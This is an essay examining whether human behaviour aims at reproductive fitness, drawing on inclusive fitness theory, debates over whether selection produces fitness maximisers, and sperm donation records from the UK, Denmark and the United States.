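# Is reproductive fitness the ultimate goal of human behaviour? The evidence from gamete donation, childlessness and evolutionary theory

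## The claim that people ultimately pursue reproductive fitness

Reproductive fitness measures how much an organism contributes genetically to later generations. Natural selection makes the variants that leave more descendants more common, so animals' bodies and behaviour often look well suited to reproduction. Since the 1970s, some biologists and anthropologists have extended this reasoning to people. They hold that humans, like other organisms, behave as if their ultimate goal were to pass on as many copies of their genes as possible, and that marriage, work and the pursuit of status make sense as means to that end.

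Several facts are hard to reconcile with this claim. A man whom a clinic accepts as a sperm donor can have many genetic children after some tests and visits, and other people will raise them, yet few men apply. Many people who could have children choose not to. *Social versus reproductive success*, a 1986 paper, reviewed evidence that wealthier and more successful people now have lower reproductive fitness. Its subtitle calls this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, as the evolutionary study of human social behaviour was then known.

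Whether such facts refute the claim depends on what the claim is, and its defenders and critics have had several different things in mind.

### Fitness, relatedness and the two senses of "ultimate"

An organism's fitness is its expected genetic contribution to later generations, relative to others in the population. Because fitness is an expected value, a healthy man who dies childless in an accident at twenty may have had high fitness until then. Because it is relative, a person with three children has high fitness if others in the population have two, but low fitness if they have five.

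In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton extended the measure to include relatives. Inclusive fitness adds up an individual's effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, each weighted by relatedness (r), the proportion of genes two individuals share through recent common descent. The weight is 1/2 for a child or full sibling and 1/4 for a niece or nephew. Suppose a woman forgoes one child, and her help then lets her sister raise three children who would otherwise not have been born. She loses 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 and gains 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, so her inclusive fitness rises by 0.25. Two extra children would leave it unchanged, and one would lower it. Children her sister would have had anyway are not counted.

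The same arithmetic explains why sperm donation matters so much to the argument. A man's ten children by donation count for 10 × 1/2 = 5, the same as ten children at home, provided they survive and reproduce equally well. This is true even if he never lives with them or learns their names. He would need to add twenty nieces and nephews to match them.

Biologists also use the word "ultimate" in a technical sense. Ultimate explanations concern why a behaviour exists, while proximate explanations concern how it works (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West, 2011, *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*). For example, one ultimate explanation of why a father gets up at night for a crying baby is that ancestors who responded to crying raised more surviving children. The proximate explanation is that the sound distresses him and he loves the child.

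Philosophers, by contrast, use "ultimate goal" to mean something a person wants for its own sake and not as a means to something further. The father's ultimate goal may simply be the baby's comfort. Such a goal is part of his psychology, so in the biologist's terms it is proximate. The zoologist Richard Alexander, in *Evolution, Social Behavior, and Ethics*, likewise classes intent as a proximate mechanism. Further argument is therefore needed to get from "selection favoured this behaviour because it raised fitness" to "the person wants fitness".

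### Four versions of the claim

Taken most literally, the claim is that people consciously want fitness. The relevant evidence is what people say they want, how they deliberate, and whether they change their plans when they learn that another option would spread more of their genes. Almost nobody defends this literal version. Even the philosopher David Buller, a critic of evolutionary psychology, grants that no evolutionary psychologist claims that people desire inclusive fitness as such.

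On a second reading, people behave as if they were pursuing reproductive fitness, whether or not they consciously want it. An as-if maximiser is an organism whose behaviour an observer can predict by supposing that it maximises some quantity, even if it does not represent that quantity. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins objected that people in many societies cannot calculate relatedness because they lack words for fractions. Irons and Cronk, in *Two Decades of a New Paradigm*, answer with Richard Dawkins's example of an outfielder, who catches a baseball without solving the differential equations that describe its path. On this reading, people's reports of their motives are weak evidence compared with what they do and how many descendants result, especially when circumstances change. One version of this reading is the fitness model, the hypothesis that human behaviour is best predicted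 by treating inclusive fitness as its fixed ultimate goal. Theorists dispute whether selection should be expected to produce as-if maximisers at all. Allen et al. (2013) report the as-if reading as a common interpretation of Hamilton's result and reject the claims made for the theory behind it.

The claim may also mean only that selection designed people for fitness. This historical claim could be true even of people who have no children, because a mechanism that raised fitness in the ancestral environment (the past conditions under which selection favoured it) may keep operating after those conditions have gone. For example, couples who use contraception still feel sexual desire. To test the claim, researchers must check whether a mechanism's features fit a problem that ancestors faced, and a count of living children is poor evidence for that. Symons (1990) argued in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*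 that anthropologists' studies at the time measured whether behaviour was adaptive now, and so could not test any hypothesis about the design of the mind.

The final version of the claim is that people ought to pursue fitness. Records of births and donations do not bear on it directly, and the leading proponents of the other versions reject it. When Alexander writes that a person "should" treat others so as to maximise inclusive fitness, he puts "should" in quotation marks and presents the sentence as a description of what past moral codes amounted to. He adds that evolutionary understanding contributes little to choosing the goals of an ethical system. Irons and Cronk also hold that being natural cannot justify a behaviour.

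### The proponents' case

The anthropologist William Irons, who worked among the Yomut Turkmen of Iran, asked whether human social behaviour tends to take biologically adaptive forms. He allowed that natural selection acts through many intermediate environmental, developmental and physiological causes. In 1979 he hypothesised that evolved tendencies lead people to behave in ways that maximise their inclusive fitness. He also predicted that, if people strive for cultural success because striving once led to more descendants, the most successful people in any culture should have the most children, however that culture defines success. Nettle and Pollet (2008) summarise the conclusion as the claim that men strive for wealth and status in order to convert them into reproductive success. "In order to" can describe a motive or a function, and Irons's measurements could support only a claim about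 function.

Turke and Betzig (1985), in *Those Who Can Do*, state without qualification that modern Darwinian theory predicts human behaviour will be adaptive, meaning "designed to promote maximum reproductive success" through descendants and other relatives. They tested Irons's version of the prediction on Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll of about half a square mile with 446 inhabitants. Most households earned only $10 to $30 a month from selling copra, while a few men earned hourly wages as teachers or health workers. Turke and Betzig used genealogies to estimate lifetime fertility, adding up the average number of births at each age. Men who held or had once held salaried posts had an estimated 7.99 children, against 5.35 for all men and 4.05 for men with neither a salary nor chiefly rank. Nearly all the salaried men had obtained their posts before or just after they began to have children, so they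 probably did not get the jobs because they had large families.

This is respectable evidence that wealth and fertility went together on Ifaluk, but weaker evidence about people's goals. Turke and Betzig attribute the link between salary and number of children to earlier marriageable status, younger wives, shorter gaps between births and perhaps better food. Men who wanted a good income and a wife, and never thought about their genes, would have produced the same figures.

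Such studies rest on a general argument that Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, calls the "argument from natural origins". If behaviour that people acquire from their culture had tended to reduce fitness, selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity for culture. That capacity survives, so behaviour should tend to enhance fitness whether people learn it or inherit it. But this argument applies only to culture's average effect over the long period in which the capacity evolved. Any particular generation, in conditions its ancestors never met, could behave quite differently. Turke and Betzig accept that selection may work too slowly to check a nonadaptive trend, and they qualify their conclusion with the phrase "at least in preindustrial societies".

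Alexander goes further, arguing that satisfaction, pleasure and happiness never exist for their own sake, but take the forms they do because of what they contributed to reproducing genes. He calls culture the cumulative effect of inclusive-fitness-maximising behaviour by everyone who has ever lived. He reasons that, if the hypothesis is right, people have evolved to deny these goals whenever they are asked about them, because deceiving themselves makes it easier to deceive others. This should make readers uneasy, because it means that people's denials can't count against the theory. Alexander does offer a way to test it, which is to check whether people behave as predicted before they have heard the predictions, so support for the theory has to come entirely from behaviour.

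El Mouden, Burton-Chellew, Gardner and West gave the most careful modern statement of this claim in 2012. Their null hypothesis, to be kept until evidence contradicts it, is that people, like all organisms, behave in ways that reveal an ultimate goal of maximising inclusive fitness. They say this does not imply that people are aware of the goal or will reach the maximum, and that evolutionary theory does not predict that humans will intentionally try to maximise anything. They argue that selection works by determining what feels good or bad. Food, sex, friendship, security and being useful to others are pleasant, while hunger, fear, failure and ostracism are unpleasant. In their account, people can choose how to satisfy these desires but cannot choose to have different ones.

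The null hypothesis is in tension with the account of pleasures, because the first is a claim about behaviour now and the second is a claim about how selection designed the mind. If people pursue food, sex and friendship because they enjoy them, then these are their ultimate goals in the philosopher's sense, and fitness explains why those goals evolved. The two claims make the same predictions as long as the things people enjoy also increase their fitness. They make different predictions about sperm donation, which can greatly increase a man's fitness but offers few of these pleasures.

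Some of the best-known evolutionary psychologists reject the idea of a master goal. Martin Daly and Margo Wilson wrote in 1988 that nobody imagines fitness to be "a superordinate 'goal' in any direct sense", and that natural selection explains behaviour at a different level from theories of motivation. *Response to Buller* reprints, with Hagen's replies, an essay in which Buller quotes this passage and then accuses Daly and Wilson of forgetting it when they discuss infanticide. They had found that parents in many cultures kill infants mostly when doing so protects the parents' own reproduction, for example when the child cannot survive. The one clear exception they reported was among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, where a taboo forbids a woman sex from the time she discovers a pregnancy until she weans the child. Some young couples killed the infant to resume their sex lives sooner, which Daly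 and Wilson thought inconsistent with evolutionary theory. Buller replies that this seems paradoxical only if the desire for sex is assumed to serve a desire for reproduction. If sex is an end in itself, people will sometimes pursue it at their children's expense, even though pursuing it led to children on average.

Hagen thinks that Buller has missed the question. He argues that parents have parental feelings as well as sexual ones, and that evolutionary theory would lead us to expect the parental feelings to be stronger. This is a fair reply, and it leaves a real puzzle about the Yanomamö couples. But the puzzle is about the relative strength of two motives, with no further desire for fitness that decides between them.

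### What would make the model usable

The fitness model could be roughly right about the past and still not help predict what people will do. To be useful, it has to predict behaviour correctly in new circumstances, do so better than rival models, and keep inclusive fitness as the only goal throughout. The last condition is the easiest to break without noticing. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, observes that it is difficult to say in advance what an agent can or cannot "really" care about. With enough freedom to choose the quantity, an analyst can describe almost any behaviour as maximising something. Alexander allows some of this freedom when he writes that, in the novel and fast-changing modern environment, people's interests lie in reproductive success or in "surrogates" of it. If income or prestige can stand in for descendants whenever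 people have none, a rich man without children confirms the model as much as a rich man with ten children does.

The Ifaluk chiefs are a milder example. Turke and Betzig predicted that high-status men would have high fertility, yet the seven chiefs had an estimated 3.30 children each, fewer than ordinary men. They suggested that venereal disease had left some of the chiefs sterile. One had fathered no child in more than forty years of marriage to three successive wives. Without the suspected cases, the average rose to 6.0. The explanation may well be correct, and the model does not imply that a man who tries to have children will succeed. But the main evidence of sterility was that these chiefs had few or no children, so the correction excluded them for the same reason they counted against the prediction. A medical examination, or an exclusion rule fixed beforehand, would have made the correction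 much more convincing.

Sahlins complained that the whole approach cannot be refuted, because it can explain kindness to kin as serving inclusive fitness and kindness to strangers as bringing a return favour. Irons and Cronk reply with a 1980 review in which Susan Essock-Vitale and Michael McGuire derived five predictions about kinship, reciprocity and helping, and ran thirty tests of them on fifteen studies of different societies. Twenty-seven came out as predicted, one did not, and two were unclear. Sahlins was therefore wrong, since the theory can yield predictions that might fail. But the review tested these predictions against the idea that kinship and reciprocity make no difference to helping, which few people believe. Someone who thinks that people simply grow fond of those they live with would have expected many of the same results.

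Allowances for error also need limits. El Mouden and her colleagues are right that a maximiser may be ignorant, mistaken or short of means, and a man reluctant to donate sperm may have reasons that an observer overlooks, such as his wife's objections or the prospect of the child contacting him eighteen years later. An analyst can legitimately include such deterrents in a prediction if they are named in advance and the analyst can say what would happen without them. If fitness is the goal, more men should donate as the deterrents weaken, and they should prefer the clinic that will use their sperm most often. If men want sex, companionship and children they can bring up themselves, most should still not donate when donation becomes cheaper and easier. Both views predict that parents will feed their own children, so that behaviour can't help us choose between them.

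## Evolutionary theory: does selection produce fitness maximisers?

El Mouden and her colleagues' null hypothesis puts the burden of proof on anyone who doubts that people maximise inclusive fitness. That is fair only if evolutionary theory gives good reason to expect maximisers. The usual argument for expecting them begins with the idea of inclusive fitness and a rule Hamilton published in 1964.

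### Hamilton's rule and the Price equation

Under Hamilton's rule, a gene that affects social behaviour becomes more common when rb > c, where c is the number of offspring the actor loses through the behaviour, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is relatedness. In the rule's general form, r is a statistical measure of how much more likely carriers of the gene are than non-carriers to have a social partner who carries it. Shared descent is the most familiar reason r is above zero.

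*Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) uses a simple model in which asexual organisms interact in pairs and offspring inherit their parent's type. Altruists help their partners, which gives the partner b more offspring and the altruist c fewer. Selfish organisms do not help. As an illustration, suppose that every organism has two offspring before any helping, that b = 3 and c = 1, and that a fifth of the population are altruists. If relatedness (r) is 1/2, an altruist has an altruistic partner with probability 0.6, and a selfish organism has one with probability 0.1. Altruists then average 2 − 1 + (3 × 0.6) = 2.8 offspring, and selfish organisms average 2 + (3 × 0.1) = 2.3. The difference, 0.5, equals rb − c, and altruists rise from 20% of the population to 23.3% in one generation. If partners meet at random, r is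 zero, altruists average 1.6 offspring against 2.6 for selfish organisms, and altruism declines.

Hamilton's rule can be derived from a more general formula, which George Price published in 1970:

Change in average p = [Cov(w, p) + E(w × Δp)] ÷ average w

For each individual, p is the frequency of the gene in its own body (here 1 for an altruist and 0 for a selfish organism) and w is its number of offspring. The covariance, Cov(w, p), is the part due to selection and measures how far individuals with more of the gene have more offspring. In the second term, Δp is the difference in p between a parent and its offspring, and E is the average over all parents. This term covers mutation and biased inheritance. Dividing by average w adjusts for the size of the next generation. In the example with r = 1/2, average w is 2.4, the covariance is 0.08, and the second term is zero because offspring are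 like their parents. The result is 0.08 ÷ 2.4 = 0.033, the same rise of 3.3 percentage points.

Both formulas describe a change in the make-up of a population. Neither has a term for anything an organism wants or aims at, and the altruists in the example could be bacteria. In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2017) compares the general version of Hamilton's rule to the fact that a candidate wins the US presidency with more than 269 electoral college votes. The state-by-state breakdown adds up to the national result, but it doesn't cause or predict it. Similarly, b and c in the general rule are statistics that researchers calculate from the population, and they don't necessarily measure the effects of anyone's behaviour. Allen and his colleagues gave the example of a "hanger-on" gene whose carriers seek out very fit individuals. The calculated b would be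 positive, even though the carriers help nobody.

Inclusive fitness, by contrast, is a property of an individual and counts the effects of that individual's behaviour. A true formula about populations does not show, without further argument, that individuals maximise their inclusive fitness.

### Four claims about maximisation

Biologists can mean several things by "selection maximises fitness". Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* sorts these meanings by whose fitness is meant, and by whether the claim is about evolution's equilibria or its direction of change. Birch defines a phenotype as any observable trait, including behaviour.

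| | Where evolution comes to rest | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Average fitness of the population** | MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its average fitness is at a maximum | MAX-B: selection reliably moves a population towards higher average fitness |
| **Fitness of each individual** | MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the feasible phenotype that maximises its own fitness | MAX-D: selection reliably moves a population towards the point at which every organism has that phenotype |

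The fitness model is about individuals, not population averages, so it needs something like MAX-C or MAX-D. Selection does not always raise a population's average fitness, although people often defend the model by saying that it does. It does so in models with a single gene locus (one position in the genome), random mating, differences in survival only, and fitnesses that do not depend on how common each type is. Outside these conditions, average fitness can fall substantially. If partners meet at random in the example above, each member of a population made up entirely of altruists has four offspring. A selfish mutant among them has five, so its type spreads until everyone is selfish and has two. Selection alone has then halved average fitness. Average fitness can fall even without social behaviour. In a model with two gene loci that P. A. P. Moran built in 1964, it declined because sexual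 reproduction kept breaking up the combinations of genes that had served the parents well.

Defenders of the hill-climbing picture have often appealed to R. A. Fisher's 1930 "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which seems to rule out such declines. The theorem is correct, but it covers only part of the change in average fitness. Suppose half the population are altruists and partners still meet at random. Altruists average 2.5 offspring, selfish organisms 3.5, and the population 3. A generation later, only 41.7% are altruists. If each type had kept its old average, the population's average would have risen to 3.08. Fisher proved that this hypothetical change can never be negative. But with fewer altruists to help them, both types have fewer offspring, and the actual average is 2.83. Selection caused that fall too, so Birch concludes that Fisher's quantity cannot be the whole effect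 of selection.

MAX-C is easier to reconcile with this case. In the all-selfish population, no organism could do better by switching to altruism while the others stayed selfish. Game theorists call such a state a Nash equilibrium. It can persist even though every organism would be better off if all were altruists. Someone who believes that individuals maximise their fitness can therefore accept that average fitness often falls. Sickle-cell anaemia is a more serious problem for that view.

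### A stable population with many unfit members

People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene variant are partly protected against malaria, while people with two copies have sickle-cell anaemia. Suppose, for illustration, that where malaria is common, fitness is 0.8 for people with no copies, 1 for people with one copy, and 0.2 for people with two.

If the variant makes up 20% of the copies in the population, random mating gives 64% of people no copies, 32% one copy and 4% two. Average fitness is (0.64 × 0.8) + (0.32 × 1) + (0.04 × 0.2) = 0.84. The variant's share of the next generation is (0.16 + 0.008) ÷ 0.84, which is 20% again. This equilibrium is stable. From 30%, the variant's share would fall to about 27.5% in the next generation, and from 10% it would rise to about 11%. Average fitness is 0.83 at both 10% and 30%, so the population does settle where its average fitness is highest,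 as MAX-A requires.

MAX-C fails, however, because at equilibrium 68% of people in each generation are born without the best available phenotype, and 4% have only a fifth of the best fitness. Selection cannot eliminate this last group, because when two of the fittest people, who each have one copy, have a child, that child has a one in four chance of inheriting two. Even if everyone had one copy, average fitness would fall from 1 to 0.75 in the next generation, as a quarter of the children would inherit no copies and another quarter would inherit two.

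This example concerns blood cells, and a person with sickle-cell anaemia might still behave in whatever way best promotes fitness given the illness. But the genes behind a behavioural disposition could work the same way. A stable population would then keep producing people whose dispositions lower their fitness.

In reply, the biologist Peter Hammerstein compares an evolving population to a streetcar. It may make several temporary stops, which depend on genetic details, before it reaches a final stop where every individual is making its best response. The sickle-cell equilibrium would be a temporary stop, since a mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia could spread and end it. On this view, MAX-C still holds as a claim about the very long run, provided that the right mutations occur and the environment stays the same until they do. The argument doesn't support MAX-D,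 because it doesn't guarantee that a population will reach the final stop. In models that resemble rock-paper-scissors, one type replaces another in an endless cycle and the population gets no closer to an optimum.

Birch thinks population genetics does not support any of the four claims as a universal principle, but that it would be hasty to call all four false. He thinks biologists should look for the conditions under which selection does maximise fitness and check whether a given trait evolved under them.

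### Grafen's formal Darwinism

The biologist Alan Grafen has made the most sustained attempt to give the idea of the maximising individual a mathematical basis. In *Formalizing Darwinism and inclusive fitness theory*, he describes the aim of his "formal Darwinism project" as capturing mathematically how mechanical inheritance and reproduction can produce the appearance of design. He starts from the Price equation and a tool from economics called an optimisation programme, which consists of a set of options and a quantity that depends on the option chosen. An individual solves the programme if no other option in the set would give it more of that quantity. For social behaviour, the quantity is inclusive fitness.

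He connects the two halves using two conditions. A population has "scope for selection" if its members differ in expected fitness, and "potential for positive selection" if some feasible phenotype would have an advantage if it were present. Grafen then proves four links. If everyone behaves optimally, there is neither scope nor potential. If everyone falls equally short of the optimum, there is potential but no scope. If individuals differ in the quantity they attain, every gene changes in frequency according to its covariance with that quantity. If there is neither scope nor potential, everyone behaves optimally. The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that inheritance is fair, that all individuals face the same options with the same consequences, and, in the social case, that the effects of different individuals on one another's reproduction add up.

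These results link gene frequencies to individual optimality, but Birch argues that they do not establish MAX-C. The sickle-cell figures show why. At the stable equilibrium, people differ in fitness, so there is scope for selection, and the links do not count this state as an equilibrium. A population in which everyone has one copy of the sickle-cell gene has neither scope nor potential for selection, yet its mix of genotypes changes within a generation. Grafen himself has written that the way his links hold in such cases seems to contain "an element of evasion". Birch later gave a more charitable reading in *Fitness maximization*, in which Grafen has defined a special kind of equilibrium and MAX-C is true of it. It is still not known whether evolving populations tend to reach such equilibria. Defending the fitness model requires an answer, because the model is a claim about how actual people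 behave.

### When the effects of helping do not add up

The assumption that effects add up matters a great deal for social behaviour, because people often achieve more together than the sum of what each could do alone. Okasha and Martens dropped this assumption in a model of altruists and selfish organisms, and worked out which type would spread. They then imagined two rational players with a given goal in the same situation, and asked whether the players would settle on the behaviour that selection favours. If so, organisms evolve to behave as if they had that goal.

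When effects are additive, inclusive fitness passes the test. Players who maximise their own payoff plus r times their partner's choose altruism exactly when rb > c. Another goal, which Okasha and Martens took from a 1979 paper by Grafen, also passes. It is a weighted average of the payoff a player actually gets (weight 1 − r) and the payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does (weight r). The two goals lead to the same choices here, so even perfect agreement between behaviour and inclusive fitness wouldn't show that inclusive fitness was the quantity being maximised.

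The two goals can favour different behaviour when a pair of altruists gets an extra benefit, d. Take r = 1/2, b = 4, c = 3 and d = 0.8. Two altruists gain 4 − 3 + 0.8 = 1.8 each, while a selfish organism with an altruistic partner gains 4. A player who maximises inclusive fitness, and whose partner is helping, gets 1.8 + (1/2 × 1.8) = 2.7 by helping and 4 − (1/2 × 3) = 2.5 by refusing. Two such players would therefore keep helping each other, but selection would eliminate altruism. In a population almost entirely of altruists, a rare selfish organism has an altruistic partner half the time and averages 2, more than the altruists' 1.8. A player with the 1979 goal would refuse to help, as selection favours, because that goal assigns 1.8 to helping and 2 to refusing.

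Gardner and his colleagues point out that Hamilton's rule still holds in such cases if b and c are recalculated as population statistics. Okasha and Martens agree, but deny that the recalculated values can serve as an individual's goal. The values change as the gene becomes more or less common, and a goal that changes with gene frequency explains nothing. The same restriction applies to the fitness model, because it treats inclusive fitness as a fixed goal.

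Paternotte, however, sees no decisive reason to bar the recalculated values, since economists already accept preferences that depend on what might have happened, such as regret. He also extends the positive result by proving that the 1979 goal gives the right answer in every symmetric game with two players and two actions. He thinks it fails in a game with three actions (cooperating fully, partly or not at all), because full cooperation is always an equilibrium for the rational players while its evolutionary success depends on relatedness. This counterexample is weaker than he suggests. By his own formulas, full cooperators do best at any relatedness from zero upwards once the cooperative gene is common enough. Relatedness changes only how common the gene must be, and he does not work out what the 1979 goal implies about that threshold. Still, he is right that this research has not found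 one quantity that individuals maximise in every kind of interaction.

### Redefining inclusive fitness

In *The Strategic Reference Gene*, Fromhage and Jennions (2019) think biologists can keep inclusive fitness if they define it differently. Hamilton's definition subtracts any part of an individual's reproduction that is due to others, to avoid counting the same help twice. When effects are not additive, it is unclear how much to subtract. Fromhage and Jennions propose counting all of an individual's own offspring, plus its effects on relatives' offspring weighted by relatedness. Other biologists had dismissed this "folk definition" as a mistake. Their definition makes sperm donors easier to deal with, because all of a donor's genetic children count in full. Under Hamilton's definition, someone would have to decide how much of each child's existence is due to the people who raise it.

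Their argument depends on how a gene spreads if it rarely affects behaviour. In the population of altruists with d = 0.8, a gene that made its carriers refuse to help on rare occasions would gain the carrier 2.2 each time and cost the partner 4.8. Half of the partner's loss counts, so the net effect is −0.2 and the gene would decline. But a gene that made its carriers refuse every time would spread, as the earlier calculation showed, because selfish carriers would often be paired with each other. Fromhage and Jennions call this tendency to meet one's own behaviour in a relative the "mirror effect". They argue that genes elsewhere in the genome would benefit from suppressing a gene that spreads only through the mirror effect, much as they tend to suppress genes that get into more than half of an animal's sperm by unfair means. Over the long run, organisms should therefore come to look designed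 to maximise the folk version of inclusive fitness.

This plausibly explains why models with one all-powerful gene might be misleading, but it is largely a heuristic argument about what tends to happen over many generations. Fromhage and Jennions use their measure to compare the phenotypes available to an individual at a given time and in a given social environment. They do not claim that inclusive fitness rises as a population evolves.

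### The reply that the assumption is close enough

Defenders of inclusive fitness can grant much of this. Grafen has acknowledged that it is not realistic in general to assume that effects add up, and he allows that substantive exceptions to fitness maximisation may be found. Stuart West and Maxwell Burton-Chellew, who helped propose the null hypothesis, were more confident. They wrote in 2013 that behavioural ecology has "an extremely solid theoretical grounding", and cited Grafen's work in support. Birch thinks they were too hasty.

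The best case for inclusive fitness treats it as an approximation that works when evolution proceeds by small steps. Suppose that animals give an alarm call with probability q when they see a predator, and that a mutant calls with probability q + 0.01. Calling reveals the caller's position, so an animal that has just called may benefit less from a neighbour's call. This breaks the assumption that effects add up. But the mutant's direct effects on itself and its neighbours are proportional to 0.01, while the interaction between two mutants is proportional to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, which is small enough to ignore. Grafen, West and Gardner follow Hamilton and Fisher in expecting complex adaptations to arise through many such small changes. Fisher compared evolution to focusing a microscope by turning the knob at random. A tiny turn has about an even chance of improving the focus, while a large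 one will probably overshoot. Later work by H. Allen Orr suggests that the early steps of an adaptation are often larger than Fisher thought, so the approximation should be better for the later ones.

Birch accepts this defence in a limited form. Over a long series of small changes, some helping the actor and others its relatives, inclusive fitness gives a constant standard for what counts as an improvement. An individual's own number of offspring can't serve as that standard, because selection will sometimes favour a change that reduces it. But having a standard doesn't guarantee improvement, and Birch treats the claim that organisms come close to maximising inclusive fitness as an empirical conjecture that may hold in some populations some of the time.

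That is enough to justify much ordinary biology. Researchers who study animal behaviour seldom know which genes are involved, so they adopt the working assumption that the genetic details will not matter, which Grafen named the "phenotypic gambit". It has produced many hypotheses worth testing. It can do the same for human behaviour, but its usefulness does not justify presuming that people are fitness maximisers until someone proves otherwise.

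### From a theorem to a person

Even if someone solved the remaining problems and proved that selection makes human social behaviour maximise inclusive fitness, the theorem would still be about the average effects of inherited differences in the environment where selection acted on them. We could infer little from those averages about any one person. For example, if people with one disposition averaged 4.2 surviving children over many generations and people with another averaged 4.0, the first disposition would spread even if many of the people who had it died childless.

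These arguments would support even weaker conclusions about people in a new environment. The biologists Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, whose work supports Hammerstein's long-run argument, expect optimal outcomes only if the "regime of selection" stays the same while a population moves slowly from one genetic equilibrium to the next. They expect a population in a newly colonised habitat to be near a short-term equilibrium instead. The small-step defence has a similar limit. It applies to small changes in behaviour, such as a slightly higher chance of giving an alarm call, but fathering dozens of children through a clinic is a very large departure from anything earlier men could do.

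Grafen's optimisation programme also compares only the options in a specified set. Sperm banks and contraceptive pills did not exist when selection shaped human desires, so people's success with the earlier options does not show how they will choose now. A biologist can calculate that a man would have more descendants if he donated sperm, or that a woman would have more if she stopped taking the pill. But predicting that they will do so also requires assuming that whatever guides their choices responds to the number of descendants itself, even in situations their ancestors never met, and neither Hamilton's rule nor Grafen's links supply that assumption.

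## Donation records: who gives sperm and eggs, and why so few do

Sperm banks are a good test of that assumption, because they offer men descendants without sex, marriage or fatherhood. If men wanted descendants as such, they would compete for the chance to donate. In *Sage of Sex and Psyche*, an obituary of Donald Symons, Pinker (2025) remarks that sperm banks "are not plagued by reverse embezzlement", meaning that they do not have to stop men from secretly making deposits, as they would if men sought to maximise their fitness. Symons held that the effects of evolution show up in people's thoughts and desires and not directly in their behaviour. Pinker follows him and regards the absence of secret deposits as a necessary consequence of evolutionary theory, not a problem for it.

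According to a Discover magazine essay on the evolution of the mind, nobody really strives to spread their genes apart from "weirdos", such as the donors to a sperm bank for Nobel Prize winners and a fertility doctor who inseminated patients with his own semen. The doctor was a reverse embezzler in Pinker's sense, so the crime does exist, and the argument depends on it being rare.

The argument is that a child conceived by donation carries as many of a man's genes as a child he raises and requires far less of him, so men who cared only about copies of their genes would want to donate. Places would then be scarce, and clinics could choose from many volunteers who would give sperm for nothing or even pay to do so. In fact, clinics advertise for donors and pay them. If the argument works, it counts against both the as-if reading and the literal one.

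### Sperm donors in the UK, Denmark and the United States

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility clinics in the UK, has kept a register of donors since 1991. According to the HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026), about 800 new sperm donors joined the register in 2024. Overseas sperm banks supplied 57% of them, up from 33% in 2014. Of the several million men of a suitable age, only 300 to 400 a year become donors in the UK itself.

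About 3,500 UK births in 2024 resulted from treatment with donor sperm, according to the HFEA's preliminary figures for IVF and insemination. Dividing these births by 800 new donors gives four or five children per donor. This average is crude because a donor's children are born over several years, and donors whose sperm is imported may also have children in other countries. UK clinics should use one donor's sperm to create no more than ten families, but the HFEA's *Trends in egg, sperm and embryo donation 2020* (2022) acknowledges that other countries have different rules, so donors of imported sperm can exceed that number.

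UK law forbids payment for sperm or eggs. The HFEA told a parliamentary inquiry into egg donation that clinics may give a sperm donor up to £45 a visit for expenses. The number of patients seeking treatment with donor eggs or sperm rose from about 5,200 in 2013 to 9,200 in 2023, while the number of UK donors hardly changed. In a 2021 survey, about a quarter of patients who had used donated eggs, sperm or embryos said they were hard to get. One couple spent two years looking for a Black donor who met UK guidelines, and still had to import the sperm from America. *Danish sperm donors and the ethics of donation and selection*, a study based on interviews at a large Danish sperm bank, attributes British imports of Danish sperm to a shortage of British donors.

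The best records of who applies to donate sperm come from Cryos International, a company with sperm banks in Denmark and the United States. *An analysis of the outcome of 11 712 men applying to be sperm donors* (Pacey, Pennings and colleagues, 2023) reports what happened to everyone who applied in 2018 and 2019. Cryos used the same procedures in both countries but accepted 6.53% of applicants in Denmark and only 1.03% in the United States, or 3.79% overall. All the researchers work for Cryos or advise it, and one company's figures may not represent either country.

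| Stage | Men at this stage | Rejected | Dropped out | Went on | Pass rate, leaving out men who dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online application | 11,712 | 1,372 | 4,230 | 5,996 | 81% |
| Semen test | 5,996 | 1,312 | 25 | 4,659 | 78% |
| Medical questionnaire | 4,659 | 1,782 | 2,042 | 835 | 32% |
| Medical consultation | 835 | 82 | 12 | 741 | 90% |
| Genetic and infection tests | 741 | 135 | 2 | 604 | 82% |
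| Donation and final checks | 604 | 40 | 120 | 444 | 92% |

Cryos also put 114 men on a waiting list at the first stage, and the pass rate there leaves them out.

About 55% of applicants withdrew, stopped replying, missed an appointment or never returned the questionnaire. The acceptance rate of 3.79% therefore understates the chances of a man who is determined to donate. If the men who dropped out would have passed the remaining checks as often as the men who stayed, an applicant who never gave up would have about a 14% chance of getting through all six stages (0.81 × 0.78 × 0.32 × 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.92). The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because some men may have given up when they realised that their medical history would disqualify them.

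Danish and American men tended to drop out at different stages. Nearly 95% of the Danes who dropped out did so before the semen test, and Pacey and colleagues suspect that many were not serious or were afraid of rejection. In the United States, more than half of those who dropped out, about 2,000 men, did so after their semen had passed the test and Cryos had sent them the medical questionnaire. They may have worried about their health insurance or about revealing how they lived, or they may have applied only to get a free semen analysis, which American insurance often doesn't cover. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would be unlikely to drop out after learning that his sperm was good enough.

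### What an application is worth

Suppose a sperm bank accepts 5% of applicants and each accepted donor has 25 children. The average applicant can then expect 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 children. His relatedness to each child is 1/2, so applying adds an expected 0.625 to his inclusive fitness, compared with 0.5 for one child he brings up himself.

The assumption of 25 children per donor is generous. *Feasibility of an altruistic sperm donation program in Canada*, which models how many unpaid donors that country could recruit, uses 25 as the maximum number of births allowed per donor. With four or five children per donor, the crude UK average, an applicant would have a little over 0.2 children on average.

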